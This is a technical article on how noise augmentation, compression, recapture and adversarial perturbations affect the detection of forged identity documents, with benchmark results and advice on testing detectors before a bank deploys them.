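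The assumption that noise preserves the label therefore holds for "Spanish identity card" at σ = 0.5, but not for "forged". As with unrecognisable faces, the network may then rely on other clues. For instance, if most of the forged examples come from one country, it may become more likely to classify any card from that country as forged.

Shrinking an image can also erase security printing. Al-Ghadi, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Identity Documents Authentication based on Forgery Detection of Guilloche Pattern*, trained a network to compare guilloches, the fine interwoven curves printed on many identity documents. A standard card is 85.6 mm wide, so each pixel covers 0.09 mm if the card spans 1,000 pixels and 0.38 mm if it spans 224. Curves 0.1 mm thick would largely disappear at the smaller size, even without added noise.

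### How small the evidence is

Researchers measure forgery detectors with two error rates from the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, which is 50% for guessing.

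Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, tested how much it helps to focus forgery detection on a card's portrait and text fields. They used FantasyID, a public set of 362 invented identity cards with real faces, in designs representing 13 countries. Their program cuts out the portrait and the text fields, resizes each to 224 × 224 pixels, and classifies them separately.

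| Input for detecting altered text | EER |
|---|---|
| Fields outlined by hand | 0.98% |
| Fields found automatically | 18.46% |
| One broad crop around all the text | 35.80% |
| Whole card, separate network | 47.53% |

The classifiers in the first three rows had the same design, so most of that difference comes from the crops. A broad crop leaves fewer pixels for each letter and includes more unaltered background. The whole-card network is harder to compare with the others because Kumar and colleagues trained it from scratch on this small dataset, while the others used features from a network already trained on ImageNet.

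Altered portraits were harder to detect, with an equal error rate of 22.45% even with hand-drawn crops. The program gives the whole card the score of its most suspicious field, because an average would let several genuine fields outweigh a forged one.

### Attacks on document-type classifiers

Noise and adversarial perturbations are easier to study when the task is to recognise a document's type. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023) used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 black-and-white page images in 16 categories, such as emails, advertisements and news articles. They shrank the pages to 240 × 240 pixels, trained two convolutional networks, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50, and attacked the networks on 1,000 test pages.

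The researchers tried three defences: compressing and decompressing each page as a JPEG, averaging its three colour channels, and adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps. BIM is a repeated gradient attack like PGD, and MIM adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. For the last column, the researchers computed the changes on an adversarially trained version of the other network.

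| Network and defence | No attack | BIM | MIM | MIM from the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, none | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.9% |
| EfficientNetB0, averaged channels | 90.8% | 76.9% | 16.8% | 83.1% |
| EfficientNetB0, JPEG | 86.8% | 78.8% | 6.7% | 73.3% |
| EfficientNetB0, adversarial training | 89.0% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50, none | 89.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 81.7% |
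| ResNet50, averaged channels | 89.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 81.8% |
| ResNet50, JPEG | 86.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 78.1% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 87.3% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 86.3% |

JPEG compression seems to protect EfficientNetB0 from BIM, but MIM cuts its accuracy to 6.7%. Even the changes computed on ResNet50 do more damage than BIM, although BIM has full access to EfficientNetB0. Athalye and colleagues listed this as a sign of a failing attack, so the 78.8% accuracy under BIM probably overstates the protection.

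Adversarial training worked much better, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, compared with about 11 for the CIFAR-10 network in PRBench. Like the handwritten digits in MNIST, the pages are mostly black and white, so a change of 0.02 is tiny compared with the contrast between the two. Fronteau and colleagues trained with BIM and tested mainly with related attacks, so a stronger attack might lower the scores. They also ran SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's outputs, but their table and text give different size limits for it (0.02 and 0.10).

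They did not test noise augmentation, and none of the 16 categories is "forged". A network can recognise a news article from its columns and headline without resolving any letters, so its robustness is weak evidence that it could detect an altered date.

### Forgery traces in the camera's noise

Many forgery detectors treat noise as evidence. A camera leaves a characteristic grain across the whole picture, and pasting or redrawing one area usually disturbs it. To examine the grain, a program first has to remove the picture. A simple high-pass filter subtracts the average of a pixel's four neighbours:

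$$r = x - \tfrac{1}{4}\big(x_{\text{left}} + x_{\text{right}} + x_{\text{above}} + x_{\text{below}}\big)$$

In an evenly coloured area, the filter's output r, called the noise residual, contains only grain. If an engineer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ, it leaves the filter with a standard deviation of 1.12σ, so the filter removes the picture but none of the added noise.

SRM filters, named after the "spatial rich model" used to find messages hidden in images, are more elaborate versions. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) applies three of them, each covering 5 × 5 pixels, to every colour channel and summarises the results in 27 numbers. In *Generalizing Face Forgery Detection with High-frequency Features* (2021), a network trained on SRM residuals detected unfamiliar face forgeries better than the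 same kind of network trained on ordinary colour images.

Added noise can easily hide such a trace. Suppose the camera's grain has a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.005 in a smoothly redrawn field of 600 pixels. A detector's estimate of the grain from those 600 pixels has a typical sampling error of about 2.9%.

| Added noise σ | Grain outside the field | Grain inside the field | Difference |
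|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.0316 | 0.0304 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1005 | 0.1001 | 0.4% |

Even at σ = 0.1, a modest level for noise augmentation, the difference is far smaller than the sampling error. The redrawn area would need about 140,000 pixels for the difference to reach twice that error.

Noiseprint, which Cozzolino and Verdoliva introduced in 2019, replaces the fixed filter with a network. The network trains on pairs of image patches, some from the same camera and some from different ones. It learns to give similar outputs for patches from the same camera, so it suppresses the scene and keeps the camera's pattern. An edited area may stand out on the resulting map. TruFor, a general-purpose forgery detector, combines an improved version of this map with the colour image.

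In *EdgeDoc*, George and Marcel (2025) adapted the idea to identity cards. They trained a small network on FantasyID to classify the card and mark the altered area from two inputs, the green channel of the photograph and TruFor's noise map. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns come from the 2025 DeepID competition, whose private test set had 20,000 images of real identity documents, with forged versions made by the organisers.

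| Detector | FantasyID validation | FantasyID test | Real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeDoc | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| TruFor | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

EdgeDoc made no mistakes on the validation cards but did badly on the test cards. One possible reason is a difference in compression between the genuine and forged training images. The organisers' paper, *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025), reports that the winning team noticed the genuine images used JPEG quality 95 and the forged ones quality 75. A network could use this difference to tell them apart without learning anything about forgery. The test cards also included new designs and new kinds of forgery, which could also explain the drop.

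The winning team recompressed its training patches at random quality settings between 70 and 100, which makes the misleading clue less reliable. It scored 0.991 on the FantasyID test and 0.719 on the real documents. The team had also pretrained its network on several other forgery datasets, so it is unknown how much the random compression contributed. Gaussian noise might also hide the misleading clue, but it would hide real traces of forgery too.

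### Would noise training make forgery detection worse?

Some tests add noise to forged documents but don't isolate the effect of training with noise. *VeriOrigin* (2026) hides a watermark in the genuine page, so that later edits damage it and reveal their location. On 100 forged pages, the altered field covered a median of 0.8% of the page. The method's localisation score was 0.870 with noise at σ = 8 (presumably on a 0–255 scale, or about 0.03 on a 0–1 scale). JPEG compression lowered the score far more than this mild noise did, to 0.319 at quality 90, 0.210 at 80 and 0.139 at 70. A detector that relies on the camera's own grain might react differently, because that grain, unlike the watermark, isn't designed to survive such changes.

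*Fusion Transformer with Object Mask Guidance for Image Forgery Analysis* (2024) tests forgery detectors under noise, blur, resizing and compression, but on ordinary photographs.

No published experiment appears to compare the same document-forgery detector trained with and without noise. The case against strong noise is therefore an inference from the calculations above and from Yin and colleagues' finding that noise training makes networks rely less on high frequencies, where fine printing and camera grain are most visible.

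Some added noise may still be useful in training. Phone photographs are already grainy, and a detector has to learn that uniform grain across a whole card is not a sign of forgery. Adding noise no stronger than this grain could teach that while leaving many traces of forgery visible. Keeping half the training images free of added noise, as Rusak and colleagues did, would also preserve examples with the full evidence.

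Patch Gaussian looks riskier for this task because it makes the grain uneven, which is the kind of inconsistency Noiseprint should reveal. If an engineer adds noisy patches to genuine cards and keeps the label "genuine", the network may learn to ignore a real sign of editing.

### Printing, screens and moiré

Many forgers show the camera a printed copy of a card or an image of one on a screen. *Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection* (Ruiz, Tapia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these print and screen attacks from composite attacks, in which someone alters a card or creates one with editing software and prints the result. In an injection attack, the forger sends the system an altered image file without using the camera.

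Each route leaves different traces. Printers build shades from small dots, called halftones. Photographing a screen produces moiré, broad stripes that appear because the pixel grids of the screen and the camera do not line up. If the screen's pattern repeats every 1.05 camera pixels, its frequency is 1/1.05 = 0.952 cycles per pixel. The camera samples once per pixel, so it records the difference, 1 − 0.952 = 0.048, as a stripe about every 21 pixels. Gaussian noise produces no such pattern, so according to Mintun and colleagues' similarity account, training on it should prepare a classifier poorly for moiré.

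A grainy photograph of a genuine card is still an acceptable presentation, so adding noise to a training image does not change its label. A photograph of the same card on a screen is an attack, so an engineer who adds realistic moiré, the striped pattern often seen in photographs of screens, to a genuine image should relabel it as an attack. This recapture augmentation teaches the network to react to the stripes rather than ignore them as it learns to ignore grain.

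*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) reviews several ways of producing attack images for training. One strengthens the spectral peaks of moiré patterns. Another uses CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, to make images of genuine cards look like printed or screen-displayed copies. In a comparison the paper describes, the most useful training images came from CycleGAN and texture transfer, which copies the surface pattern of real attacks. Another approach puts the distortion generator inside the training loop so that it keeps producing new attacks, much as Rusak and colleagues do with their noise generator.

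Compression alone is a poor substitute for a phone camera. *Optical Font Recognition in Smartphone-Captured Images* (2018) argues that varying the JPEG quality does not reproduce the uneven light and low resolution of phone photographs. Combining noise with compression also matters, because Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network failed on strong noise that JPEG compression had altered.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IDSPACE*, choose the degradations automatically. Their program fills card templates with invented people and can then imitate scans or phone photographs by adjusting blur, brightness, contrast, sharpness and Gaussian noise, with σ from 0 to 25 out of 255. It searches for settings that make the generated cards look like a few sample cards and that also lead existing forgery detectors to the same answers. For m sample cards xᵢ and their generated counterparts x̃ᵢ, the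 agreement of a detector f is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=f(\tilde{x}_i)\big]$$

where **1** counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With 40 sample cards, matching appearance alone gave 54% agreement for a ResNet50 detector on separate test cards. Using that detector to guide the search raised agreement to 95%. When another network, DenseNet, guided the search instead, ResNet50's agreement was still 86%.

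These figures are for card templates before the scanning or phone effects are applied, so they do not measure the benefit of adding noise. The sample cards were also mock-ups from a public dataset. High agreement is useful for testing because it means a detector behaves similarly on both sets, but the detector could be wrong on both.

### New countries, templates and devices

Privacy law makes real identity documents hard to share, so most public datasets consist of mock-ups. Ruiz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that proposed new methods, and over 60% of them used private data. According to Das and colleagues, the only public dataset taken from real documents contains small patches of Spanish cards from 30 people. Both reviews describe a "Reality Gap" between these public datasets and the documents a bank receives.

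The competitions let outsiders test detectors on private documents. In DeepID, 26 teams submitted detectors, and only six beat the TruFor baseline. The winner did far better on FantasyID than on real documents. The best F1 score on real documents, 0.788, came from the team that placed fourth overall. Das and colleagues report that no entry could reliably detect small text edits made with a specially tuned generator and blended into the background.

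Another team doubled TruFor's input width and height from 512 to 1,024 pixels to preserve fine traces. Its overall score for locating forgeries was 0.700, compared with 0.616 for the baseline.

The *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025) had a track in which teams could train on their own private data, to test how much the number of genuine images, countries and attack types matters. Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving gradually* gives the winner's EER as 6.36% and its ranking score as 14.76%. The ranking score is a weighted average of the BPCER at three thresholds, with half the weight on the threshold that accepts 1% of attacks. Microblink's *FREUID Challenge* (2026) adds forgeries made with widely available generative tools, physical alterations to printed cards, and document types that earlier datasets neglected.

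Das and colleagues also ran their own test in 2026 on designs that the detectors had not trained on. They made 140 forged cards with generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. For comparison, they used 136 images of genuine documents. These are five of the nine models they tested:

| Model | APCER, default threshold | BPCER, default threshold | EER | BPCER at 1% APCER |
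|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 13.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 73.0% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on card attacks | 27.1% | 38.2% | 29.4% | 97.1% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.7% | 76.5% | 47.1% | 97.8% |
| DeepID winner | 25.0% | 61.8% | 50.7% | 94.1% |

EdgeDoc and the DeepID winner did no better than guessing. But their developers had trained them to find digital edits, and printing and photographing the whole card again probably hid many traces of those edits. The general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini did better, though either would reject about three-quarters of genuine documents if set to accept only 1% of forgeries. Newer models may do better. The test is small, and the four photographs of each card are not independent.

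Some results on new countries are more encouraging. Das and colleagues describe a method that adapts to a new country's cards using images from only 50 people. Its average EER was 3.10% on real cards from four Latin American countries, but the tests covered only print and screen attacks, not edited text.

### Ten thousand applications

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. In this invented example, a bank receives 10,000 applications, 1% of them fraudulent. Detector A has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 3%. Detector B is the same network after training with strong noise. It wrongly rejects fewer grainy photographs of genuine cards, which lowers the BPCER to 2%, but it misses more faint edits, which raises the APCER to 15%.

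| Detector | Frauds accepted, of 100 | Genuine applications rejected, of 9,900 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without noise training | 5 | 297 | 97.0% |
| B, with noise training | 15 | 198 | 97.9% |
| Accept everyone | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

Detector B is more accurate overall than detector A, though accepting everyone would be more accurate than either. B wrongly rejects 99 fewer honest customers than A but accepts ten more fraudsters, which is three times as many. A is therefore the better choice if an accepted fraud costs more than about ten times as much as a wrongly rejected customer.

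Even detector A rejects mostly genuine applications, since only 95 of the 392 it flags are fraudulent. The competition winner had an EER of 6.36%. With an APCER and BPCER at that level, the bank would accept about 6 frauds and reject about 630 genuine customers.

### Fraudsters who adapt

The 5% APCER in this example is an average over the attacks in the test, but fraudsters can choose their attacks. Suppose 90 of the 100 fraudsters use a crude method that succeeds 2% of the time and ten use a careful one that succeeds 32% of the time. On average, five get through. If the 90 learn which method works better and switch to it, 32 get through, although the detector has not changed. If everyone can then try three times, and each attempt is independent, the number rises to about 69.

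In *Layout-Aware Representation Learning for Open-Set ID Fraud Discovery*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a study at the identity-verification company Persona. They trained a network on US documents to place similar card layouts close together, then looked for unusual clusters among 20,448 Canadian documents. They found 276 physical forgeries by fraudsters who had adapted their methods, and the existing detectors had missed 222 of them. The 276 cases are only the ones the new method found, so they don't show that the existing detectors miss 80% of all fraud.

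The training augmentation included mild blur and random masking, partly to stop the network from relying on small local details. This would be a strange choice for finding an altered digit, but it suits comparing layouts. Forgers who produce cards in bulk tend to repeat the same faults, so their cards form a cluster even when each one looks plausible alone. Tolerance of image damage can therefore help detect fraud when the evidence is spread over the whole card.

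A forger who has pasted a new date into a picture can also deliberately add grain, compress the file or photograph a print of it, which may hide the inconsistent camera noise. This trick is more useful if a noise-trained detector accepts grainy pictures as readily as clean ones.

### What to test before deployment

The most informative test would train two detectors that differ only in noise augmentation, then compare their APCER and BPCER at the threshold the bank intends to use. An average over all documents is not enough. The tester should report results separately for:

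- each kind of attack, including faint edits to a single digit, replaced portraits, prints, screens and injected files;
- countries, card designs and phones that are absent from the training data;
- photographs with real grain, blur and compression, alone and combined;
- attackers who know how the detector works and may degrade their images or try several times.

These tests need many separate forgeries. If a detector catches all 300 independent forgeries in a test, the result supports an APCER below 1% at 95% confidence. Showing the same for each of ten combinations of country and attack would take 3,000 forgeries. Photographing one forged card with ten phones is a good way to test differences between phones, but the photos still count as only one independent forgery.

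The system also needs a rule for images that do not contain enough evidence. A confidence score is unreliable here, because noise training makes the network more likely to give an answer even when the deciding detail is missing. A separate quality check should therefore measure sharpness and grain in each field, since glare or blur can hide the date of birth on an otherwise readable card. If an image fails the check, the system can request another photograph and send repeated failures to a trained reviewer.

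Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applications fail the quality check and 400 of those applicants then send a usable picture. The reviewers receive the other 100 applications. If 30 of these come from fraudsters who deliberately sent poor images and never replaced them, 30% of the reviewers' cases are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all applications. The bank should therefore measure the reviewers' APCER and BPCER on cases like these, and give the reviewers the original file at full resolution. A reviewer cannot recover a trace that noise has erased either, so the bank may need to inspect the card in person or read its chip.
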